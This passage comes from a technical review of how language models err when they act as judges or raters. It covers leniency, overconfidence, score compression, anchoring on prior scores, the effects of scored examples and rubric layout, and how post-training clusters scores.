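The weight w is the reliability of the page score, calculated with the same formula as the reliability of human scores. True performance has a standard deviation of about 15.5 points. If each image is an independent attempt with a 42.5% chance of success, luck alone gives a ten-image score a standard deviation of about 15.6 points. The weight is then 15.5² / (15.5² + 15.6²), or about 0.5. The best estimate for a worker with 7 out of 10 is 42.5 + 0.5 × 27.5, or about 56%. For a worker with 3 out of 10, it is 42.5 − 0.5 × 12.5, or about 36%.

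This calculation is approximate because the pages had different time limits, so the researchers estimated the benchmark by fitting a line to the workers' page scores and true performance. GPT-5-mini's ratings were very close to that benchmark. They followed the line 20.2 + 0.525 × page score with hardly any scatter, which gives ratings of 57% and 36% for the two workers above.

Human raters had seen the same information in an earlier experiment. When nothing depended on their ratings, their ratings were about right on average but varied widely from rater to rater. When they knew that a higher rating meant a higher bonus for the worker, they gave about 9.7 points more for the same page score. Telling the model about the bonus changed its ratings by less than 0.1 points.

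Even the benchmark compresses scores relative to true performance. A worker who types 20% of all images correctly will also average 20% on a random page. The model's line turns this into an average rating of about 31%, 11 points too high. The best possible estimates therefore overrate the weakest workers and underrate the strongest, even though their MBE over all workers is zero. Some of the compression in essay grading could have a similar cause, if the models can't judge essay quality precisely.

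### Judges that accept wrong answers

Models asked to judge whether answers are right often accept wrong ones too. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) collected 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students and had 14 models write comments to help the students fix them. The same 14 models then judged whether each comment was valid. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

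Human experts decided which comments were valid, so the reference is still a human judgement. The programs came with test cases, but these can check only the code, not comments about it. However, deciding whether a comment is valid is a narrower task than deciding how good a paper or an essay is. Of the 453 comments the experts marked invalid, 91 referred to code that the student had not written, and the other 362 made incorrect suggestions. More than a quarter of the invalid comments went undetected by all 14 judges.

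A judge that accepts most wrong answers inflates the pass rate only slightly when few answers are wrong. Experts had labelled the comments by six of the models and found about 7.5% of them invalid. By the pass-rate formula, a judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones would accept about 94% of this set, which is about 2 points too many. If half of the comments were invalid, the same judge would accept 85.5%, which is 35.5 points too many.

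Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least agreeable judge, rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. At those rates it would accept about 81% of the set, which is 11 points too few. The largest error by any judge on any of the six models was also an underestimate, with the share of valid comments by Qwen Coder Plus put at 75.2% when the experts had put it at 92.8%. Jain and colleagues describe the judges as systematically overestimating, which is true of most but not all.

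The prompt may have encouraged agreement, because it attributed the comments to a teaching assistant. The study didn't test other wordings. Its judges were models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may differ for current models.

### Confidence in their own answers

A model scores itself when it states how likely its answer is to be right. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, tested five models this way on 10,000 reasoning problems. A program built the problems by applying logical rules to facts from Wikidata, a public database, so the right answers followed from the facts. The researchers generated new problems so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

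The signed error for each problem is the stated probability minus 100% if the answer was right, or minus 0% if it was wrong. The average signed error is therefore the mean stated probability minus the percentage of right answers.

| | Right answers | Mean confidence | MBE (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | +59 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | +33 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | +30 |
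| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | +23 |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | +22 |
| Human participants | 66% | 70% | +4 |

The human participants answered problems from a subset of 2,000. They were about as accurate as GPT-4o and far less overconfident, so the difficulty of the problems alone doesn't explain the models' bias.

The models' average confidence hardly changed with their accuracy. Four of the five averaged 94% or 95%, whether they got 35% or 73% of the problems right. The size of the bias therefore depends mostly on how hard the problems are for the model. On easier problems that GPT-4o got right 94% of the time, the same average confidence would give an MBE of zero.

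Confidence did help somewhat in predicting which answers were right. When GPT-4o was completely confident, it was right about 80% of the time, and accuracy fell by about 26 points with each 10-point drop in confidence. At 90% confidence, it was therefore right only about 54% of the time. Its overestimate was about 20 points at full confidence and 36 points at 90% confidence.

Sun and colleagues also let people revise their own answers after seeing a model's. Their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but their confidence rose more, so overconfidence increased by 4.2 points when they saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw its confidence. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

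### Degrees and salaries in artificial intelligence

The subject of a question can also affect the error, even when the answer is a simple count. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, had 11 models estimate how many degrees and certificates US college programmes awarded in a given year. They compared 304 annual records for AI programmes with 304 for other computing programmes, matched on features such as region, institution size and the previous year's awards. The prompt included the previous year's number, and the right answer came from official records.

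Relative to the actual numbers, the models' estimates were 28% higher for AI programmes than for other computing programmes, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 46%. This shows a bias toward AI programmes, but it doesn't show a general tendency to overestimate, because the study gives no average signed error for either group. The estimates for AI programmes would be 28% too high if those for the other programmes were right on average, but only about 3% too high if those were 20% too low.

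Some of the difference comes from new programmes, which have no previous year to go by. Among programmes with an earlier record, the difference fell to 15%, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero. The actual award was also zero in 209 of the 608 records, so any error in those had to be an overestimate.

The same study does give signed errors for salaries. The models estimated pay for 2,004 jobs listed in US work visa applications. Their estimates averaged 11.0% above the prevailing wage for AI jobs and 3.5% above it for similar jobs outside AI. The prevailing wage is the going rate that an employer must at least match, but the prompt asked for the yearly salary. Some of the apparent overestimation may therefore reflect real pay above the going rate.

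Trabelsi and colleagues also swapped the titles of paired jobs and kept all other details the same. The AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.2%, but the reference wages for the AI jobs in these pairs were only 2.7% higher. The models had to answer within 16 tokens, with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum, so they might do better if they could reason first.

### Predicting the results of experiments

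Researchers also ask models to predict treatment effects in experiments, meaning the difference in people's average opinions or behaviour with and without a treatment. If a model rates everyone's support for a policy 10 points too high, the error cancels in the difference. Overestimating an effect is therefore different from leniency, because it means the simulated people respond too strongly to the treatment.

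*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026) tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with 469 effects. GPT-4 simulated the answers of Americans who had seen different materials, and the researchers calculated the predicted effects from these answers. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, about as strongly as the pooled forecasts of human participants did, but were systematically too large.

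In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) compared three small models' predictions with the results of a climate change experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. On scales of 0 to 100, the models' predicted effects were off by about 9 points on average, compared with about 4 for simple regression models. The models were less accurate on actions than on opinions.

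Li and Ji examined the direction of the errors for three of the experiment's 11 treatments. GPT-4o-mini overestimated the effects on belief in climate change and on support for climate policies. Its errors for environmental actions were mixed and included an underestimate for an exercise about the participant's future self. When the researchers told the model that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes do, the error for this exercise grew by 8 points, because the model's estimate was already too low.

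The direction of error also varied in two trials that encouraged vaccination against COVID-19, one in Sweden and one in Ghana. Vaccination records supplied the outcomes. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, had five models estimate each participant's probability of vaccination. Averaging the signed errors of the predicted effects over the treatments in each trial gives these figures, in percentage points:

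| Model | Sweden (five treatments) | Ghana (three treatments) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.6 | −2.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B | +8.3 | −43.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | +8.4 | −39.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | +19.2 | −2.0 |
| GPT-4o | +2.1 | −10.3 |

Four of the five models overestimated the average effect in Sweden, and all five underestimated it in Ghana. In Ghana, a small cash payment raised vaccination by 13.3 points, but OLMo 2 32B predicted a fall of 39.2 points. Sampling error in the measured effects could by itself account for the errors of OLMo 2 7B and GPT-4o in both trials and of Qwen3 32B in Ghana, but the other errors are too large for that.

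A model's error in the effect can also be small when its error in the level is large. OLMo 2 7B came close to the Swedish effects only because it predicted that about 2% of people in every group would get vaccinated, far below the real rates. Batistoni and colleagues found that untrained predictions of vaccination rates were off by as much as 75 percentage points in Sweden and, for GPT-4o, 72 in Ghana.

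Current models have done much better on economics experiments. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of experiments and asked them to predict the effects without simulating participants. The results came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 effects from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a median absolute error of 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome. Its mean squared error was 0.021, about half that of always predicting no effect (0.040).

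Vivalt also fitted lines relating the reported effects to the forecasts, with slopes of 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.90 for Claude Fable 5. With a slope of 0.86, a forecast that is 0.10 higher goes with a reported effect that is 0.086 higher, so the models exaggerated differences between effects only slightly. The earlier studies used older models, other topics and simulated participants, and any of these could explain their larger errors.

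### Vague standards and missing information

Rilke and Sliwka conclude that leniency depends on how objective the performance information is. Their worker test fits this conclusion well, but the other two fit it less well. The applications had a firmer standard than the executives, yet the model rated the applications further above 3 when given them one at a time. Replacing labels with fifths, which are more precise, raised the executives' ratings.

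Models also erred upward on other precise questions. All five models overestimated their accuracy on yes-or-no questions by at least 22 points. Most judges of the Python comments accepted wrong comments even though they had the code and the test results.

Another explanation is that models overrate when the prompt doesn't show how the items are distributed. The worker prompt gave the average and the spread, while the executive prompt gave the size of each fifth but no performance figures. Ratings fell when models saw five applications together, which gave them some of this information. For degrees, the bias toward AI was also smaller among programmes with a known previous year. But ratings did not fall when models saw five executives together, and the economics forecasts were accurate without a list of typical effects.

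The worker test can't separate these explanations because the model received both a measured score for each person and the group's average and spread. Repeating the test without the average and spread would show whether the measured score alone is enough to prevent leniency.

Neither explanation predicts the direction of error for measured quantities in general. The Fermi estimates described earlier were too high for small quantities and too low for large ones, and the vaccination predictions were too high in one country and too low in another. In these tests, models overestimate more consistently when they judge people's performance or the correctness of answers, though the worker ratings and Gemini 2.5 Pro are exceptions.

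## Experiments with examples, anchors and scales in the prompt

In experiments that change only the prompt and keep the items the same, adding a few scored examples usually brings model scores closer to the reference scores but often leaves some of the bias. An irrelevant earlier score in the prompt can lower a model's average score by up to 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5.

Most of the experiments report agreement with human raters, not mean bias error (MBE). But if the items and their reference scores stay the same, the reference cancels out:

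change in MBE = average score with the new prompt − average score with the old prompt

An experiment without human scores can show how much a prompt changes the bias, but not whether the model's scores were too high to begin with. Agreement is harder to interpret, because quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) can rise when the bias shrinks, when the model ranks the items better, or when the spread of its scores comes closer to the human spread.

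### Scored examples for interview answers

In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*, Huynh, Guerin and Callwood (2026) tested many sets of examples on interviews for healthcare degrees. Candidates explained what they would do in situations such as consoling a grieving friend, and human assessors scored each answer from 1 to 7 on nine criteria for soft skills.

Llama models of three sizes all tended to score the answers too high. For the question about the grieving friend, the researchers then gave the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, different sets of scored answers as examples. Low examples came from the 5th percentile of human scores, medium examples from the 50th and high examples from the 95th.

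| Examples in the prompt | Mean squared error (MSE) | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.44 | 0.215 |
| One low | 1.25 | 0.278 |
| One high | 1.22 | 0.257 |
| Three low | 1.18 | 0.329 |
| Three medium | 1.17 | 0.299 |
| Three high | 1.27 | 0.280 |
| One low, one medium, one high | 1.17 | 0.363 |
| Two low, one medium, one high | 1.16 | 0.329 |
| Four high | 1.45 | 0.212 |

One example of each kind gave the best agreement. Huynh and colleagues report that high examples alone reinforced the overestimation, while low examples alone didn't show the model where the top of the scale was, so it failed to identify the stronger answers. The table partly supports this. Three high examples did worse than three low ones on both measures, and four high examples did no better than using no examples.

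But a single high example reduced the MSE about as much as a single low one, so some of the benefit may come from seeing any scored answer. The prompt without examples stated only that 7 was the highest score and didn't describe the other levels, so even one example gave the model some information about how the assessors used the scale.

The researchers found that when the prompt had four or more examples, the model's scores drifted toward the score of the last one. The published results don't compare the same examples in different orders, which would test this directly. The drift didn't always increase the error, since the lowest mean squared error in the table comes from a prompt with four examples.

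The rise in QWK from 0.215 to 0.363 doesn't prove that the overestimation shrank. The study gives no MBE, but the QWK formula given earlier sets limits on it. Rearranged, it says:

V_m + V_r + MBE² = MSE / (1 − QWK)

The right-hand side is about 1.83 without examples and 1.84 with one of each kind. The variance of the human scores, V_r, was about 1.02, so the variance of the model's scores, V_m, and MBE² add up to roughly 0.8. The bias was therefore at most about 0.9 points with either prompt. If the examples lowered MBE², they must have raised V_m by the same amount. The figures would also fit a model that ranked the answers better with the examples but was just as lenient. They are approximate because the published MSE and QWK are averages over nine criteria.

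The MSE also remained high. A program that gave every candidate a 5 on every criterion would have an MSE of about 1.06, lower than any in the table, although its QWK would be zero.

Huynh and colleagues also tried choosing examples automatically. For each answer, a search program found the three most similar past answers and put them in the prompt. QWK was only 0.292, because most past answers had high scores, so the examples did too. Replacing one of the three fixed examples with a similar answer of about the same level gave 0.329, still lower than with all three fixed examples.

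Splitting up the task produced a larger improvement. One call to the model cleaned up the transcript, and nine more each scored one criterion, using three examples chosen for that criterion and a description of the score levels. QWK rose to 0.533, but the gain can't be attributed to the examples alone because so many things changed at once.

With this design, a model could have both the highest agreement and the largest error. On the same question, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest QWK of four newer models (0.692) and also the highest MSE (1.11). Llama 4 Maverick had a QWK of 0.650 and an MSE of 0.71. By the formula above, Gemini's scores must have been more spread out than Llama's, more biased, or both. Gemini might be preferable for ranking, but Llama would be better for getting scores at the right level.

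Removing the examples also lowered Llama 4 Maverick's QWK on two sets of narrative essays from the Automated Student Assessment Prize, from 0.638 to 0.508 on one and from 0.663 to 0.503 on the other. Replacing the detailed marking guide with a generic one lowered QWK slightly less. The study reports only QWK for these essays, so the effect on leniency is unknown.

### Examples for every point on the scale

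Examples seem to be less effective against score compression. In the Clock Drawing Test, a screening test for cognitive impairment, patients draw a clock that shows ten past eleven. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had several models score 597 of these drawings from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). There were about 100 drawings at each score.

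When GPT-5 scored the drawings without examples, 57 of the 97 with a reference score of 0 received a 1, and 60 of the 100 with a reference score of 5 received a 4. The researchers then added 30 scored drawings to the prompt, five for each score.

| GPT-5 | No examples | 30 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Scores within one point of the reference | 92% | 94% |
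| Correct scores for drawings with a reference of 0 | 35% | 41% |
| Correct scores for drawings with a reference of 5 | 22% | 52% |

Most of the improvement at the ends of the scale was at the top. GPT-5 correctly scored 30 more drawings as 5, but only about six more as 0. Any wrong score for a drawing that should get a 0 is at least one point too high, so GPT-5 still overrated these drawings by at least 0.59 points on average, compared with at least 0.65 before. In screening, these errors matter most because they can hide severe impairment.

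The study doesn't report MBE, but it may have gone up, because the extra 5s raised the average score by more than the few extra 0s lowered it. Unless scores in the middle of the scale fell, the examples made GPT-5 slightly more lenient overall as well as more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 tends to avoid extreme scores, though it can give them. They cite as evidence that it gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings with a reference score of 4. But it gave a 5 to only 22 of those with a reference score of 5. A model that merely avoided 5s should give more of them to the better drawings. GPT-5 may have been unable to distinguish 4s from 5s by the human raters' standard, which would also explain why examples helped so much there.

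Some of the compression isn't specific to language models. The researchers' best image network, trained on such drawings, also erred toward the middle of the scale on 25.6% of the drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5 without examples. The limits of the scale and noise in the human scores can both produce such errors.

The researchers also removed the medical language from the prompt to test whether it made the model cautious. The mean absolute error rose from 0.67 to 0.82, and GPT-5 correctly gave a 5 to only 5% of the best drawings. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 compressed their scores even more than GPT-5 did, and adding examples didn't eliminate the compression in either model.

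### A person's own past ratings

Scored examples can also show a model how one person rates things. Ryu and Yanaka (2025), in *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, had eight models predict a user's rating of a film, a recipe or a book. The reference score is the user's actual rating, so disagreement between raters isn't a problem. One prompt described five items and gave the user's ratings of them. Another also included the user's written reviews.

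Adding the reviews raised the rank correlation in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, and lowered the root-mean-square error (RMSE) in 21. For films, the correlation for OpenAI's o3 rose by 0.147 and its RMSE fell by 13%. The two models tested with the same ratings but other people's reviews did worse than with ratings alone, which indicates that they were using the content of the reviews and not just benefiting from a longer prompt.

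Neither measure shows whether the predictions were too high or too low, but the models mostly stayed within the range of the examples, which were five earlier ratings by the same user. Of the 702 actual film ratings, 183 were outside this range. Even with the reviews, o3 predicted a rating outside it only 59 times, GPT-4.1 44 times and Claude Sonnet 4 97 times. A model that stays within the range will overrate a film that the user rated below all five examples and underrate one that they rated above them.

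For recipes and books, most ratings were at or near the maximum, and the models given reviews did worse than predicting the average of the user's five past ratings. Predicting a high rating every time works well on such data. Models that react to every complaint in a review may predict ratings that are too low, but the study doesn't report the signed errors that would confirm this.

Ryu and Yanaka also asked the models to write the review they thought the user would write before predicting the rating. Gemma 3 12B mostly predicted 6s and 7s for films without this step. Writing the review first spread the predictions out and raised the correlation, but it also raised the RMSE. A wider spread helps the ranking but makes the error larger when a score moves in the wrong direction. Adding an instruction to think step by step brought back many of the neutral scores, perhaps because the model then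 listed both likes and dislikes and chose a number in between.

### Prior knowledge and examples

A model's prior knowledge about a quantity limits how much examples influence its estimate. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how prior knowledge and examples combine. They had five models predict measured quantities in 20 scientific datasets, from prompts with up to 100 examples.

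When the prompt gave the variable names but no examples, the median R² was −0.335. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average, so the models did worse than if they had predicted the average every time. The median rose to 0.346 with five examples and 0.865 with 100. Unlike a correlation, R² falls when all the predictions are too high or too low, so part of the gain may come from reducing that kind of error. Including the variable names raised R² by 0.343 with five examples, but by only 0.04 with 100.

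In these datasets the input names and the examples agree, so the datasets can't show which has more influence. The researchers therefore created tasks in which the two conflict. In one, the model predicts how far a beam bends, which depends much more on the beam's depth than on its width. At first, all the examples had equal depth and width, so the model could tell which input mattered more only from the names. The researchers then replaced some of these examples with ones in which the roles of depth and width were swapped.

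They measured which version a model followed with a relation score:

T = log[ŷ(u, v) / ŷ(v, u)] / log[f(u, v) / f(v, u)]

Here ŷ(u, v) is the model's prediction for inputs u and v, and f is the true formula. Suppose swapping the inputs should quadruple the result. T is 1 if the prediction quadruples and 0.5 if it only doubles. If the prediction falls to a quarter of its original value, T is −1, which means the model has followed the swapped formula.

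The prior weight compares the relation score with and without meaningful names, using the same examples:

prior weight = (T with names − T without names) / (1 − T without names)

The prior weight is 0 if the names make no difference and 1 if the model follows the names completely and ignores the examples. When all five examples contradicted the names, the median relation score across the five models was −0.24 with names and −0.86 without them, which gives a prior weight of 0.62 / 1.86, or about 0.33. The average weight over prompts with one to five contradicting examples ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash. In prompts with 20 examples, the weight fell toward 0 as more examples contradicted the names.

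If leniency works similarly, three examples might correct one model and barely affect another. This is only an analogy, because Ma and colleagues studied physical quantities rather than ratings and didn't report MBE. A high prior weight can also help. When the examples couldn't show which input was which, Gemini 3 Flash's predictions were off by 17%, compared with 46% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

### Earlier scores as anchors

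Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move toward an earlier number, even an irrelevant one. Anchors are common in automated scoring because programs often keep a previous score in the prompt when a model scores a revised text.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4.0 as the pass mark. The basic prompt contained the task, the text and the marking guide. A second prompt added that the text was a revision. A third also gave an attempt number and a random prior score between 0 and 3.99. Each model scored each text 100 times with each prompt at each of four temperatures.

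| Model | Change in average score, third prompt against basic prompt | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. Because the texts were the same, MBE fell by the same amount as the scores. But no human scored the texts, so the lower scores could be more accurate or less. If a model normally scored 0.4 points too high, a low prior score in the prompt could make its average look right just by offsetting that error.

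When GPT-4.1 scored one piece of creative writing with the basic prompt, the probability that its score began with a 5 was 0.926. Adding a prior score to the prompt reduced this to almost zero and raised the probability of a 4 from 0.074 to almost one. The average score fell by less than a full point, from 5.00 to 4.36, because the model could write decimals after the 4.

Prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9 all had about the same effect. With ordinary anchoring, the lowest prior score should lower the new score the most. The model may have treated any prior score in this range as a sign that the text had failed before.

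However, the researchers chose this text because the effect was strong, and other tests gave different results. When GPT-4.1 scored a summary, its score rose by 0.267 points for each additional point in the prior score, so its score was about 0.8 points higher with a prior score of 3.9 than with one of 1.0. Of three Llama models, only the smallest showed the shift between digits, and the shift was weak.

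When GPT-4.1 was told to ignore prior scores, the value of the prior score no longer affected its scores for the summary. But they were still 0.46 points lower with a prior score than without one, compared with 0.43 before the instruction was added. The instruction also raised the score from 4.25 to 4.50 when there was no prior score. Asking for a step-by-step analysis widened the gap to 0.63 points.

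The experiment can't show that the prior score alone caused the drop, because the third prompt also contained an attempt number. All the prior scores were below the pass mark, so it is also unclear whether a high prior score would raise scores. Lowering the score may also be reasonable, because the prompt presented the random number as a real earlier judgement, and a human rater might look harder for faults in a text that had already failed.

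In a separate test with human labels, Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort 219 marketing messages into three compliance categories. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the prompt included a wrong earlier label. This drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the model's labels were too high or too low.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, used both high and low anchors, in questions that ask for an estimate. In one type of test, they first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, such as 2,500 for the number of fjords in Norway, and then asked for the answer itself. They measured the strength of the effect as:

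anchor index = |median answer after the high anchor − median answer after the low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|

An index of 0.5 means that moving the anchor by 100 changes the typical answer by 50. In another type of test, an irrelevant number came before the question. For example, a sentence about a slot machine that stopped on 114 preceded a question about the weight of a pelican.

Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if the effect was both statistically significant and fairly large. By this count, anchoring affected from 22% of the questions (for a Qwen3 reasoning model) to 61% (for a very small Qwen2.5 model). High anchors can therefore cause overestimation, but these percentages don't show how often they do, because both criteria ignore the direction of the change. An answer that moved away from the anchor counts as much as one that moved toward it, and the researchers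 mention that answers moved away on a few questions.

### Rubric order, labels and reference answers

The layout of a marking guide changes many individual scores but usually has little effect on the average. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) became interested in the problem when they added one example of a 4-point answer to a prompt for judging a financial assistant, and the scores of unrelated answers shifted. In the experiments for *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, five models scored other models' answers from 1 to 5. They reversed or shuffled the descriptions of the five scores, or replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals.

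These changes altered between 16% and 52% of the scores, depending on the model and the collection of answers. But for every model except Qwen3 8B, the smallest, the distribution of scores stayed about the same, so most of the increases and decreases must have cancelled out.

When the descriptions ran from 5 down to 1, 23.6% of GPT-4o's scores on one collection changed. The average absolute change over all answers was 0.29 points, so the MBE can't have changed by more than that and probably changed by much less. The correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.567 to 0.584. Shuffling the descriptions raised it further, to 0.595, but the researchers advise against shuffling because it usually lowered the correlation for other models.

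Reference answers had a stronger effect. A reference answer is a sample answer to the same question with its score, so it works much like a single scored example. When that score was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 models tended to give other answers a similar score. A reference answer with a score of 2 could therefore make a model that otherwise scored too high score too low.

A reference answer with the top score of 5 didn't have this effect, and it gave the best or nearly the best correlation with human scores. A perfect answer to the same question shows the model what a complete answer contains, while a strong interview from another candidate mainly shows how one person got a high score. This may explain why high examples worked poorly in the interview study.

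Adding top-scoring reference answers to the prompt changed 35% to 49% of the scores. Across all answers, the average size of the change was 0.41 to 0.77 points. Li, Dou and colleagues don't report whether scores rose or fell on average, so the better correlation doesn't show that the judges became less lenient.

### The length of the scale

The range of the scale also affects how well models and people agree. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six models rated the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Raters could use fractions on all three scales, so the shorter scales didn't force them to be less precise. Across all tasks, the average human and average model scores agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. For some tasks, including MT-Bench, which tests chatbot conversations, agreement was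 best on a different scale.

The measure here is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for absolute agreement. With two sets of scores and many items, it is almost identical to QWK, so the higher agreement on the 0–5 scale doesn't show that models overestimate less on it. The students also rated every item again on each scale, which changed the reference scores, so any difference between scales could come from the students as well as the models.

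On MT-Bench and on a collection of summaries, a model's scores on different scales often disagreed even after the researchers converted them all to a range from 0 to 1. An error equal to 10% of the range on a 0–10 scale may therefore be a different percentage on a 0–100 scale, even with the same model and items.

### When a few examples reduce overestimation

A peer-review experiment described earlier gives the clearest evidence that examples can lower the average score. GPT-5-mini was lenient at first, and giving it one reference paper for each possible rating lowered its average score by about half a point, but it remained lenient.

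Examples are most likely to help when the rest of the prompt contains little information about how people use the scale, as in the interview study. Rating several job applications together gives the model some of the same information, and this also lowered GPT-5-mini's ratings. Examples help less when the model can't distinguish two levels. Giving GPT-5 five example drawings scored 0 and five scored 1 did little to stop it from confusing the two scores.

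A poor choice of examples can replace one bias with another. Mostly strong examples can keep a lenient model lenient. Examples with similar scores can pull the other scores toward that level, as the reference answers did. In a long prompt, the last example may have too much influence on the score. The direction of the new bias depends on the examples and their order, not on the quality of the items.

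Such a swap is easy to miss in a test set of mostly weak items. Suppose a model follows the line used earlier, 1.5 + 0.5 × reference score, and adding low-scoring examples to the prompt lowers all its scores by half a point. Its scores for items with a reference score of 2 go from half a point too high to correct, while those for items with a reference score of 5 go from one point too low to 1.5 points too low.

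## Score probabilities before and after post-training

Prompt wording explains only part of a model's bias, so researchers have also looked for causes in the model itself. Post-training often makes a model's scores cluster around one number, which leads to overestimation if that number is above the average reference score. Using the model's most probable score instead of its probability-weighted average can add an error in either direction. Researchers have also attributed overestimation to favourable ratings in training text, training toward agreeable answers, and the model's preference for text it finds probable. The evidence for these explanations is mostly indirect.

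### Four models before and after post-training

In January 2026, Sato and colleagues compared Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B before and after post-training. The models scored translations in seven language pairs, grammar corrections in one English and two Japanese collections, and the difficulty of words in nine languages, all on a scale from 0 to 9.

Before post-training, the distribution of scores varied between models and languages. Afterwards, scores for translations and grammar corrections clustered around 8. These distributions looked similar across datasets, even though the human scores differed.

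The researchers measured clustering by kurtosis:

kurtosis = (1/n) Σ ((x_i − x̄) / s)⁴ − 3

Here x̄ is the average score and s is the standard deviation. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 0. Kurtosis is high when nearly all scores are close together and a few are far away, relative to the typical spread. For English-to-German translations, Gemma's kurtosis rose from 0.27 to 128.17. A set of scores would have a kurtosis of about 128 if 99.25% were 8s and the rest were 7s.

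| English to German | Kurtosis before | Kurtosis after | Correlation with human scores before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.27 | 128.17 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.41 | 52.92 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.53 | 21.05 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.53 | 4.21 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

(The study also gives Qwen2's later kurtosis as 21.05 in one place. That is Llama 3's figure, so it is probably a copying error.)

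Kurtosis rose in all 12 grammar comparisons and in 30 of the 36 for word difficulty, but in only 15 of the 28 for translation. Llama 3 and Qwen2 account for 11 of the 13 translation exceptions. But narrow scoring does not always produce high kurtosis. If a model gave half the translations a 7 and the other half an 8, the kurtosis would be −2, the lowest possible value.

Among the post-trained models, those with higher kurtosis had lower correlations with human scores. The correlation between the two measures was −0.60 for both translation and grammar. Gemma and Mistral had higher kurtosis and lower correlations than Llama 3 and Qwen2 in every language pair, so differences between languages don't explain this. But the clustering may not have caused the poor scoring, since a model that can't distinguish good translations from bad ones may default to the same score.

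Post-training usually made the models better raters despite the clustering. The correlation between their scores and human scores rose in 24 of the 28 translation comparisons and 8 of the 12 grammar comparisons. All four translation exceptions involved Gemma.

The base models' wider spread doesn't necessarily mean that they score better. Sato and colleagues suggest that these models may have followed the instructions so poorly that their scores were close to random. For example, base Mistral's scores for English-to-Chinese translations had a correlation of only 0.04 with human scores. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) identifies a related problem with its own comparison of base and post-trained judges. Post-training makes the model a usable judge and may also add knowledge of the subject, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two effects.

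Clustered scores also aren't necessarily overestimates. A model that gave every translation an 8 would have a mean bias error (MBE) of +2 if the human scores averaged 6, but −0.5 if they averaged 8.5. Sato and colleagues report kurtosis and correlation, not MBE, so their results don't show that post-training made the models more lenient. In the essay audit described earlier, the new version of a model was more lenient than the old one in two cases and more severe in three.

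Kurtosis still rose in most comparisons on the word-difficulty task, where a high score means a hard word rather than good work. This helps rule out the explanation that scores cluster only when high scores are praise.

Clustering in translation was weaker for Nepali and Sinhala than for German and Chinese. The researchers suggest this is because post-training data contain less Nepali and Sinhala text, but they couldn't check because the developers don't fully disclose their data.

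### Temperature, calibration and score range

Sato and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the clustering, using the English-to-German translations and the English grammar corrections. They first raised the temperature, which spread out the scores, especially for the models with the strongest clustering. But correlation with human scores was highest at a temperature of 1.0 for Gemma and 0.7 for the other three models, and higher temperatures could lower the correlation.

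The second method, distribution calibration, gives less weight to numbers that the model overuses. For each item, the researchers took a weighted average of the ten sampled scores, with weights proportional to:

w(y) = q(y) / p(y)

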